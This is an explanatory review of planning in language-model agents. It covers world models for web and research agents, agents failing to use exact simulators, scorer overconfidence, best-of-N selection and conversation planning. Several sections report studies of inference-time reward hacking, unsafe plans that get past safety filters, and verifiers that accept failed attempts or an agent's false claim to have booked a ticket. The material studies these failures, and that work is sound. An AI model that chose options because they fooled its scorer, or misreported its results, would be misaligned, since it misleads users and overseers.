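Gu and colleagues found a more specific cause for WebDreamer's trouble. To look two steps ahead, the language model has to generate an action for a page it has only predicted. It tended to generate actions that would help with the task, whether or not the predicted page offered them. On a predicted airline page, for example, it might click a button for a free 24-hour reservation even if the prediction included no such button. Every branch can then appear to succeed, so the branches get similar scores that no longer separate good first actions from bad ones.

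In the flight example, the planner had to predict what would happen after the $20 charge to find out why the hold was useful. A scorer can make up for a one-step horizon by judging how promising the predicted state is, as WebDreamer's does when it rates a page as on the right track. But its three-point scale is crude. A confirmed ticket would probably count as a completed task and score 1, while the hold would score 0.5, so WebDreamer would buy the seat even if all its predictions were correct.

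### How well language models predict web pages

WebDreamer's results reflect the whole system, not just the quality of its predictions. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested prediction separately. For 100 tasks from WebArena, the set of simulated websites, they recorded a correct action and the page it led to. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had to choose between the true next page and a similar page from the same task. The models averaged 54.75%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and people did much better.

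In a second test, the models had to pick the correct action out of ten. They averaged 49% when given only the current page. When the prompt also included the page each action would lead to, they did much better, with GPT-4o rising from 53% to 73%. So these models could make good use of outcomes they were shown, even though they could not predict them.

GPT-4o helped WebDreamer despite being so poor at telling similar pages apart, because a planner only needs predictions good enough for the scorer to rank a useful action above a useless one. Gu and colleagues tested this on 141 pages from 44 tasks. With GPT-4o's predictions, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one on 81% of the pages.

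Only 52% of the tasks had no failure on any page. This is close to what a success rate of 81% per page would give, since tasks averaged 3.2 pages and 0.81^3.2 is about 51%. Every prediction in this test started from a real page and looked only one step ahead. This keeps errors from compounding across predicted steps, but an agent that makes many decisions in one task will still make some bad ones.

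Chae and colleagues next trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict better. A web page is long and most of it stays the same after a click, so they trained the model to describe only what changes. They compared four versions of their agent on 200 WebArena tasks:

| What the scorer received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The action, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| A prediction from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini | 17.5% |
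| A prediction of the whole next page, from a trained model | 14.5% |
| A description of what changes, from a trained model | 22.0% |

The best version solved only eight more tasks than the version without predictions, so the difference between the first and last rows could be partly due to chance. The middle rows, like Gu and colleagues' results with the untrained Qwen model, show that a poor world model can be worse than none. On all 812 tasks, the trained world model raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. Koh and colleagues' tree search reached 19.2% but took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 seconds for simulation.

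The researchers also examined 50 wrong predictions by hand. In 42% of them, the model had invented details, such as products that the shop did not sell. In 26%, it was wrong about how part of the site works. For example, it predicted good search results even though the agent had typed a new keyword without deleting the old one. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful, such as a prediction that the user would see a comprehensive layout of order functions. Vague predictions are hard to notice as errors because they contain nothing false, but they don't help the scorer rank one action above another.

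They also compared ways of using predictions. On map tasks, an agent that simulated several actions and chose among them solved 22.3%. An agent that proposed one action, saw its predicted result and could then revise it solved 13.4%, only slightly more than the 11.6% solved by an agent with no world model.

If invented content is the main problem, an agent could look up real outcomes instead of imagining them. Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, did this for WebArena's sites. Before the test, simple exploring agents wandered around each site, and a language model summarised what every action had led to. The agent consults this record, which the researchers call a cognitive map, when it looks ahead. It also reduces the value of a planned sequence according to how uncertain each step is:

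adjusted value = value × (1 − *U*₁) × (1 − *U*₂) × …

*U* is the uncertainty of a step. Three steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each keep 73% of their value, so the planner accounts for compounding error when it compares long and short plans. If nobody has explored a step, the map returns a generic placeholder.

WebATLAS solved 63.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up subset of WebArena, compared with 47.9% for the agent it was built on. Much of the gain came from the map, which raised the score to 57.4% on its own when it held summaries. A map of raw pages lowered the score to 44.8%. Cheng and colleagues did not test the map and the high-level planner together without lookahead, so the lookahead's contribution is unknown.

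A map of this kind suits the parts of a site that stay the same, such as which menu leads to the order history, but not details that change, such as which seats are available tonight. An exploring agent also has to make a purchase to record what happens after one, which is harmless on a copy of a shop but expensive on a real airline's site.

### Seer: training the predictor and the scorer separately

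Researchers have since extended world models from web pages to tools in general. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a series of tool calls, receives predicted responses from a world model, and revises the draft until it has a workable plan. The agent makes no real calls while planning, but errors can compound because the plan relies entirely on predicted responses. Seer, from November 2026, predicts only one call ahead.

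In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind LATS, tried to improve small research agents that could run on a user's own device. Such an agent answers a question by searching the web and reading pages. Its language model stays unchanged and proposes up to *k* actions at each step, each a search, a page visit or a final answer. A second model, the simulator, predicts what each search or visit would return. A third, the value estimator, scores the history so far with the imagined response added at the end. The program then executes only the highest-scoring action, adds the real response to the history and discards the imagined ones.

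The simulator learned from 700,000 real tool calls and their responses. It receives only the call itself, such as the search terms, and none of the conversation. This makes it possible to use one simulator with many different agents. The estimator learned from a million partial histories of research attempts. The training target for a history at step *t* of an attempt with *T* steps was:

target = 0.95^(*T* − *t*) × *R*

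*R* is 1 if the attempt ended in the right answer and 0 otherwise. A history four steps away from a correct answer therefore has a target of about 0.81, and every step of a failed attempt has a target of 0. A high score means an attempt looks likely to succeed soon. The score ranks histories, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability of success.

On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 13.6% without Seer, 29.1% with Seer when it considered four candidate actions per step, and 41.7% with 32. Running the agent four times and taking a majority vote gave 21.4% and used far more real tool calls. A 9-billion-parameter agent rose from 22.3% to 50.5% with 32 candidates.

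Zhou and colleagues built both the simulator and the estimator from a 9-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the small agent. This size difference cannot fully explain the small agent's improvement, because the same simulator and estimator also improved a 397-billion-parameter agent on all five sets of questions. With four candidates, that agent's score on GAIA rose from 68.9% to 76.7%.

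The improvement came from training. In a preliminary comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested RAP, an older method that prompts the agent's own model to do the predicting and scoring. With RAP and four candidates per step, the 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 8.0% over the benchmarks, compared with 8.3% without planning and 18.8% with Seer. The 9-billion-parameter agent averaged 13.9% with RAP, 14.2% without planning and 25.2% with Seer. Small models that choose searches poorly apparently also predict the results poorly.

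The most informative experiment varied what the estimator received. It could score an action without any response, with a predicted response, or with the real response, which the program got by executing all four candidates. These are the GAIA scores for four of the eight agents tested:

| Agent size (parameters) | No planning | Estimator, no response | Estimator, predicted response | Estimator, real response |
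|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 38.8% |
| 9 billion | 22.3% | 31.1% | 35.9% | 45.6% |
| 122 billion | 67.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| 397 billion | 68.9% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 71.8% |

For the two small agents, the estimator alone raised the score more than the predictions did. With the 4-billion-parameter agent, scoring actions without any response added 9.7 points, and using predicted responses added another 5.8. Using real responses instead would have added a further 9.7 points, which were lost to the simulator's errors. Scoring with predicted responses beat scoring without any response for seven of the eight agents and tied for the other, with an average gain of just under three points across all eight. Replacing real responses with predicted ones lowered the score for six of the eight.

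In the last row, the largest agent surprisingly did better with predicted responses than with real ones, probably by chance. The scores move in steps of about one point, so the test must have roughly a hundred questions, and five points is about five questions.

More candidates can make up for imperfect predictions. With 32 simulated candidates, six of the eight agents did at least as well as they had with four real ones. But a smaller number did better than 32 in 14 of 40 combinations of agent and benchmark, partly because a longer list gives an imperfect scorer more chances to make mistakes. Each extra candidate also takes computing time on the user's device, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long users would have to wait.

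Some of the simulator's predictions are exact. Given the address of an astronomy paper and a request for the NASA award behind it, the simulator produced the correct award number, 80GSFC21M0002. The model could not have derived this number from the web address, so the number must have been in its training data. Such recall is very useful for research on pages that seldom change. But tonight's seat availability on a flight is not in the training data, so a simulator that relies on memorized data would have to guess.

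### When exact predictions did not help

Even a perfect world model usually did not help agents much in tests by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, January 2026). This is surprising given how much prediction errors hurt Seer's agents.

They gave nine models that accept images four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding an object in a simulated home, moving things with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. On each turn, the agent could either act or try its actions in the copy first. These are the average success rates when the agent had no copy, when it could use one, and when its instructions told it to simulate before acting:

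| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When models could choose whether to use a simulator, six did worse than they had without one, one did not change, and the two GPT-5 models improved slightly. When they were required to use it, all nine did worse.

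Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three points. The first is deciding when to simulate and what to try. Many agents simulated unnecessarily, or tested only the action they already favoured. The second is interpreting the result. Agents misread what the simulation showed, or trusted their original belief over it. The third is acting on the result. Some agents simulated repeatedly without making progress, or kept changing their plans. Agents that simulated more often succeeded less, though this may be partly because they simulated more on tasks they found difficult.

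The classification of the failures is fairly reliable but not exact. GPT-4o did most of it by comparing pairs of attempts, and it agreed with the researchers on the main cause in 82% of 60 cases they had examined themselves.

The rules of the test probably caused part of the damage. An attempt ended after 15 turns, and simulating used up a turn just as acting did. When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini made about 12 simulation calls in an average attempt of 14 turns, which left only about two turns for real actions. No agent could do well at most of these tasks in two turns, so the fall from 27% to 4% is weak evidence of how well the model understood its simulations. Optional simulation took up fewer turns, so the smaller losses there are better evidence of poor judgement.

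GPT-5 is the exception. It used the simulator in only about a fifth of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on the box puzzles. A sensible agent would also use the simulator occasionally, and where a wrong move can't be undone, since falling into a hole ends the attempt and a box pushed into a corner is stuck. But the lake and the puzzles were small parts of the test. GPT-5's overall gain was one point, and each model attempted each task only once.

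Qian and colleagues left out Gemini and Claude because of the cost, and tested no model newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Their results therefore don't show whether the agents on sale in December 2026 can use a world model. If the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reflects a real trend, newer models may well do better.

### Why one planner gained and the other agents lost

Seer's small agents improved a lot with flawed predictions, while larger models in the foresight study did worse with perfect ones. The most likely explanation is a difference in what controlled the simulations. In Seer, a fixed program simulates every candidate action at every step, a trained estimator compares the results, and the simulated responses are then discarded. In the foresight study, the agent's model had to decide whether to simulate and how to interpret the results, which stayed in its history among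 the real ones.

GPT-4o's results support this. Its accuracy rose by 20 points when Chae and colleagues showed it the true outcomes of ten actions side by side and had it make one choice. Its success rate fell by four points when Qian and colleagues let it decide when to consult an exact simulator. The information was equally good in both cases, but the tasks were very different. The first involved choosing a link on a web page, and the second mostly involved moving around a space.

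A planner seems to need both a fixed program that handles the simulations and models that are good at predicting and scoring, whether through training or because they are large. RAP follows a fixed procedure, but it didn't help the small agents, because their own models had to predict and score. WebDreamer did well with a fixed procedure and no special training, but it used GPT-4o to predict and score.

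The turn limits also differed. Seer's agents had up to 100 real steps per question, and simulations did not count towards that limit. A useless simulation harms an agent much less when simulating does not use up a real step.

Nobody has yet separated these explanations. An obvious test would keep Qian and colleagues' tasks and exact simulator, but have a fixed program simulate every candidate action without using up turns, then have the model choose once from the results. If GPT-4o then improved, the problem would be how agents manage their simulations, and engineers could fix it with a better program around the same model. If GPT-4o still did worse, the model would be failing to understand outcomes even when they were correct and complete, and neither a better world model nor a better program would help much.

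## Scoring options, and why choosing the best magnifies mistakes

A planner can predict every outcome correctly and still choose badly if it misjudges which outcome is best. In the flight example, the scorer valued arriving tonight at $1,000, so it ranked the hold first, the purchase second and asking the customer last. If it had used $400 with the same predictions, it would have ranked asking the customer first, at $0, and the purchase last, at −$80.

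The planner picks the option with the highest score, so an error that raises an option's score also makes the planner more likely to pick that option. Reward hacking means choosing options that score high because the scorer overrates them. Despite the name, this can happen without any intent to cheat.

### What a scorer has to go on

The simplest scorer is the language model itself. The program prompts it to rate an option, as Tree of Thoughts and WebDreamer do. This needs no training, but a model that missed a problem when it proposed a plan may miss it again when it rates the plan.

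*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks. The models wrote code for the tasks, then reviewed the results and estimated the chance that each one worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% against an actual rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%.

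Overconfidence alone does not change a ranking. If a model adds 40 points to every rating, the best option still comes first. Accurate ratings matter only when the planner decides whether to act or hand the job to a person. Ranking requires successes to get higher ratings than failures, and the models did this little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the success higher 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%. The two attempts in each pair came from different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a model would rank several attempts at the same task.

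Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised the figure to 64% for Claude and 57% for Gemini, but not for GPT-5.2-Codex. With only 100 tasks, these changes could be due to chance. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of working to a one-line repair that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

Self-rating works much better when an option contains everything needed to check it. A reader can check a mathematical solution line by line, but a plan to buy a plane ticket doesn't show whether the customer still wants to travel. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each mathematics problem, rate every solution repeatedly, and compare the closest contenders in pairs. It solved 8 of 15 problems from the AIME competition this way,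 compared with 4 by majority vote and 1 with a single attempt. For one problem, only one of the 200 solutions was right, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. The model rated the right solution at 98% and those 124 at 36%.

A second kind of scorer, like the value estimator in Seer, learns from the outcomes of past attempts. It can be small if the training data suit the job. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on annotated failures, which picks the best of several attempts by an agent. It raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts. Scout's advantage was smaller on software repair, where it had less training data. A learned scorer is least reliable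 in situations that were rare in its training data, such as a new kind of fare.

The third kind is an outside check, such as running a program's tests or querying a database. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence such a check can use into three sources. The agent's own record shows what it tried and what it claims. The screen shows what the application displays now. Stored files and databases show what the application saved. For the cancelled flight, the agent may report that it has booked the seat, and the screen may show a confirmation page, while the airline's records contain no ticket because the payment failed a moment later.

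Their system, VeriCUA, looks around the application, writes a list of requirements, and gathers evidence for each. It doesn't accept the agent's claim as proof, and it abstains if the evidence is insufficient. They compared it with a model that judges screenshots and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. The middle columns give the share of failed attempts that each method accepted as successes:

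| Test set | Model judging screenshots | Generated program | VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Part of the improvement comes from abstaining, because undecided attempts count as rejections in the table. That suits a company choosing which attempts to trust, but a customer waiting for a ticket would need someone to handle the undecided ones.

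A check also has to look for things nobody requested. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with a separate step for this, because no list of requirements can name every unwanted extra, such as a warranty added to an order. The verifier also gives two scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result. An agent that does everything right but is stopped by a login page it has no password for can get full marks on the first score and fail the second. A planner that used only the first score might treat the unfinished job as done.

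This verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed attempts, while two older judges accepted at least 45% and at least 22%. The verifier ran on a newer model, which may explain some of the difference.

Outside checks are usually the most trustworthy way to score an option, but they can't be run on the result of an action the assistant hasn't taken. Before buying the seat, the assistant can check whether the seat is free, whether the card is valid and how long a hold lasts. It has to rely on a rating or a learned value to judge the predicted result of the purchase.

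### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose an assistant has five plans that are all worth $300 to the customer, and a scorer whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the five scores will average about $416. With 100 such plans, it will average about $551, because a longer list gives more chances for a large error in a plan's favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

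A plan with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with the same $100 standard deviation as the errors, and the errors are independent of the true values. The top scorer among 100 plans will then look about $355 better than average and really be about $177 better. With ten plans, the real advantage is only about $109, so the planner still does better with 100.

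True quality falls only when the scorer's mistakes are concentrated among the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues analyse this by replacing each score with its percentile *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If *r*(*u*) is the average true quality of options at that percentile, then:

average true quality of best-of-*N* = ∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) · *N* · *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

The factor *N*·*u*^(*N*−1) describes where the best of *N* samples is likely to fall. As *N* grows, almost all its weight shifts toward *u* = 1, so the scorer's accuracy on ordinary options hardly matters.

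Take an invented scorer that ranks the lower 95% of options perfectly, with true quality equal to *u*, while the top 5% are worthless options that happen to fool it. The formula gives:

| Options sampled (*N*) | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

The scorer is right about 19 options in 20, and yet sampling 20 options gives a worse result than sampling one.

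Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under conditions that best-of-*N* meets, true quality either rises throughout as *N* grows, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. So if an engineer finds a peak, increasing *N* further will not produce a higher one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that, with a small language model and a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at *N* = 512. The scorer tended to give higher scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were correct, and larger samples contained more such answers.

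Zhao and colleagues found no such fall up to 200 samples. They looked only at problems for which at least one sampled solution was right, so the result depended on whether the model could recognise it. Accuracy on these problems rose with the number of samples, even though the model had more wrong solutions to reject. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that is clearly argued and therefore easier to verify. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) concluded that additional attempts help only if the scorer can tell a success from a plausible failure, which fits both results.

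### How a few unsafe options get past a filter

Many systems choose between options using two models, a safety filter that removes options it classifies as unsafe and a scorer that ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how errors in the two models can combine. They call it safety hacking when the system chooses an unsafe option that passed the filter.

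Suppose that 1% of the plans an assistant samples charge the customer's ticket to her employer's card. The filter lets them through because the card is saved in her account. They also outscore every safe plan, because they cost her nothing. The assistant then makes an unsafe choice whenever at least one of these plans is in the sample:

P(unsafe choice) ≥ 1 − (1 − 0.01)^*N*

If 1% of plans are unsafe in a way the filter misses, the probability that at least one such plan appears among *N* independent samples is 1% for a single sample, about 10% for *N* = 10, at least 63% for *N* = 100 and at least 99% for *N* = 500. With a better filter, it takes more samples for such a plan to become likely. If only one plan in 10,000 is unsafe in this way, the probability still reaches 63% at *N* = 10,000.

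Wachi and colleagues use "contamination" for the unsafe options that pass the filter and "amplification" for the growing chance that one of them is selected. Amplification occurs if unsafe options increasingly dominate the very highest scores, even if some safe options outscore them. The chance of an unsafe choice then approaches 100% as *N* grows, even if the filter and the scorer are both very accurate on average.

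In a test with real models, researchers sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. A separate classifier decided which answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at *N* = 1 to 13.4% at *N* = 256. With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. So when the same unsafe answers get past the filter, choosing the highest-scoring option can raise or lower the share of unsafe choices, depending on how the scorer ranks the options that pass. All the requests sought harmful answers, so these rates do not apply to ordinary customers.

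The theorem covers independent samples, not tree search. In beam search or Monte Carlo tree search, early scores affect which options the search generates next. Wachi and colleagues say this may amplify filter errors even more, but they did not test it.

### Two tests on simulated robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a trained policy proposed up to 75 short movements. The scorer simulated the first five control steps of each movement and weighted safety and task progress equally. Safety violations included touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The arm then made the movement with the highest score.

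The researchers could make the scorer perfect or flawed as they wished. The perfect scorer used an exact copy of the simulator. For the flawed ones, they added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 cases ten times for each setting and pooled the three kinds of flaw:

| | One movement | 75 movements, flawed scorers | 75 movements, perfect scorer |
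|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Violated a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Best-of-*N* therefore helped on average, even with flawed scorers. With these scorers, it achieved about half of the perfect scorer's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. A company that counted only completed tasks would miss most of the damage.

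In some groups of tasks, more options did harm. In the hardest tasks involving a human hand, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, increasing the options from 30 to 75 movements cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues selected this group after seeing the results, and it had 50 runs per setting, so the fall in safe completion was six runs. Safe completion also fell when they used 18 repetitions per case, from 77% to 64%, but the group was still a selected one. These results are evidence that more options can do harm in some tasks, but provide little evidence of how often they do.

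The mechanism is clearer in a task where the arm had to place a frying pan. When the scorer misjudged positions, raising *N* from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the true score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed the task with this scorer, but it always did with a perfect scorer at large *N*.

A stricter safety rule did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues rechecked saved decisions, considering only movements that the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of decisions in which the top-scoring movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 with five options to 161 with 75 options. Some of that rise may come from 268 decisions that they left out of the five-option count because the scorer predicted none of the five movements to be safe. But no rule that relies on the scorer's predictions can reject an unsafe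 movement that the scorer predicts to be safe.

An ordinary accuracy check may not reveal that a scorer will mislead a planner. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained scorers on pairs of clips of a simulated robot doing a task, with the better clip in each pair labelled. For one scorer, a person labelled 300 pairs showing a robot opening a drawer. That scorer agreed with 97% of the labels held back for testing, the best result of any scorer they trained. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer in all ten runs. When a planner searched hard for the movements that this scorer scored highest, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the true return fell by 76%, from 898 to 216.

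The person could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner seems to have needed those close comparisons. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but with only the clear-cut pairs it never did. A planner compares many small variations on one plan, so most of its comparisons are close. Another scorer was 88% accurate on held-back labels, but its scores for the planner's own options had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true values.

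### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-*N* chooses option *i* at random with probability

P(*i*) = e^(β·*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β·*s*ⱼ)

where *s* is the score. With β = 0, every option is equally likely, and with a very large β, the method becomes ordinary best-of-*N*. On the robot arm, moderate values raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. Violations fell too. With errors in position, the gain was only about one point. The best β differed each time, and the researchers found it by trying several on the same tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat optimistic.

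Soft selection suits a robot choosing among dozens of similar movements better than an assistant choosing among three very different actions. With β = 0.01 per dollar, the flight assistant would place the hold 58% of the time, buy the non-refundable ticket 32% of the time and ask the customer 10% of the time. Few customers would want an assistant to buy a non-refundable ticket at random.

Recalibrating the weights helps when one part of the score is less reliable than another. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, take a small set of options whose true quality they know and adjust each scorer's weight until the combination selects better options. Khattar and colleagues combined this with soft selection on the robot arm. In the selected group where safe completion had fallen from 82% to 70% between *N* = 30 and *N* = 75, it now rose from 80% to 86%. With the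 same flaw, however, the new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all 57 cases kept out of the fitting. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, recalibration lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%.

With errors in position, the fitted weight for safety was zero. The weights were fitted to give the best combined score, and the noisy safety predictions apparently contained too little useful information to receive any weight. Violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. An engineer who fits weights automatically should therefore set a minimum weight for safety or keep safety out of the fitting.

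Pessimism lowers the score of unfamiliar options, on the grounds that the scorer is most likely to be wrong about them. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and those errors become a penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

A larger λ makes the planner more cautious. On the school mathematics problems, the penalty raised accuracy at *N* = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, above the 79.3% peak without it. On a much harder set of reasoning problems, the reward model was so misleading that the system did better without it, scoring 22.1% with the penalty alone, 11.0% with both and 1.7% with the reward model alone.

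Unfamiliar options can also be good. If past customers rarely used holds, a pessimistic scorer might reject the hold for the cancelled flight and buy the seat instead. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-*N* that provably prevents reward hacking, but notes that the variant may be too conservative in practice. Wachi and colleagues tested a pessimistic method that limits how strongly the choice can favour high scores. This keeps amplification bounded, but can't remove unsafe options that have already passed the filter. With the Skywork reward model, the method made unsafe choices 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-*N*.

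Capping the score is a simpler form of caution, because it keeps an extreme value from outweighing everything else. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a tight cap on each token's score prevented reward hacking in a method that steers text as a model writes it.

An independent check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first scorer. Wang and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which all scorers are equally accurate and their errors have the same correlation η. A group of *m* scorers is then worth

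*m* / (1 + η(*m* − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Asking the same language model for ten ratings may therefore add little.

Bakshi and Bose saw the effect when people compared the planner's options. They used 100 of these comparisons to decide how much the planner should rely on its scorer. When the person who had labelled the training data made the comparisons, the planner relied on the scorer too much and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With another person's comparisons, it searched very little and opened the drawer every time.

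Even a good check accepts some failures. On OSWorld, about one in five of the attempts that VeriCUA accepted had failed. If an agent retries until an attempt passes, the check acts as a filter, as in the employer's card example, and every retry is another chance for a bad attempt to pass.

The last remedy is to stop the search earlier. Bakshi and Bose proved how large a gain best-of-*N* can guarantee if the engineer knows only the standard deviation σ of the scorer's errors across the options:

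guaranteed gain = top score − average score − σ·√(*N* − 1)

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five scores averages 1.16 above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51 above it. The guaranteed gain is therefore positive only if σ is below about 0.58 for five options, or 0.25 for 100. Typical errors do less harm than this worst case, but these limits show how much more accurate a scorer has to be before a company can safely let it choose from a long list.

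HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of options with known scores and known true quality to calculate the best stopping point, which is the *N* or β at which true quality peaks. The company has to obtain the true values first, for example from expert reviewers, and would presumably have to recalibrate whenever it changes the scorer or the model that proposes options.

Bakshi and Bose used their 100 comparisons in a similar way, to set how hard the planner searches. When the comparisons were based on the true values, this was the safest method they tested. On the drawer and plate-sliding tasks, it achieved 86–94% of the return of the policy that copied demonstrations, so the planner did slightly worse than the same robot without one.

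They got a better result by using half of their 500 labels for clips of what the planner did when it searched with an early version of the scorer. The true return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. It reached 975 when they also subtracted a penalty wherever five scorers disagreed, compared with 898 for the policy without planning. The labels came from a program that knew the true values, with some noise added, so labels from people might help less. For the flight assistant, the equivalent would be to have people rate the plans that its planner ranks near the top, including the close calls.

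## Planning a conversation by simulating the user

When an assistant plans a conversation, its actions are replies and questions, and the next state is the conversation so far plus the user's answer. The world model is a user simulator, a model that plays the user. Users may answer the same question with a date, a complaint or silence, whereas a web page usually responds to the same click in the same way. The score often comes only at the end of the conversation, because it may take several turns to find out whether a question was useful.

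Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, write the choice of a reply as:

chosen reply = the reply *a* with the highest Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [*R* + γ·*V*(*s*′)]

The sum covers every conversation *s*′ that could follow, each weighted by how likely the user's reply is to lead to it. *R* is the reward for this turn, *V*(*s*′) is the most reward the assistant can expect from then on, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Asking the flight customer a question brings no immediate reward, so all its value comes from *V*(*s*′).

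### Google's live test

Google tested a conversation-planning system on real users almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. The system, which Cohen and Boutilier described in 2023, talks about animals and plans with learned scores instead of a search tree. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) explain how they built and tested it.

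The assistant puts each reply together from short pieces. Separate programs propose up to 30 candidates for the next piece, such as a fact, an animal sound or a quiz question. The planner adds the highest-scoring one and repeats this until the reply is complete. To train it, a dozen paid raters held about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and rated its choices from −3 to 7. The planner learned to predict this target for each piece:

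target = rating + γ × (highest score among the candidates at the next step)

Each step's score includes the score of the step after it, so a dull question can score well if it tends to lead to something interesting later.

In December 2021 and January 2022, a small random share of Google Assistant users talked to the new planners, while others talked to a version trained to pick the best next piece. With the most successful planner, conversations were 30% longer. Users gave 8% more cooperative answers to its questions, 32% more explicit praise and 18% less explicit criticism. They also turned down its suggestions more than twice as often, partly because it ended 20% more of its turns with a question. However, the share of answers that were cooperative also fell by 9.5%. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable in exchange for trying new topics. The better feedback supports their view,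 although users rarely gave such feedback.

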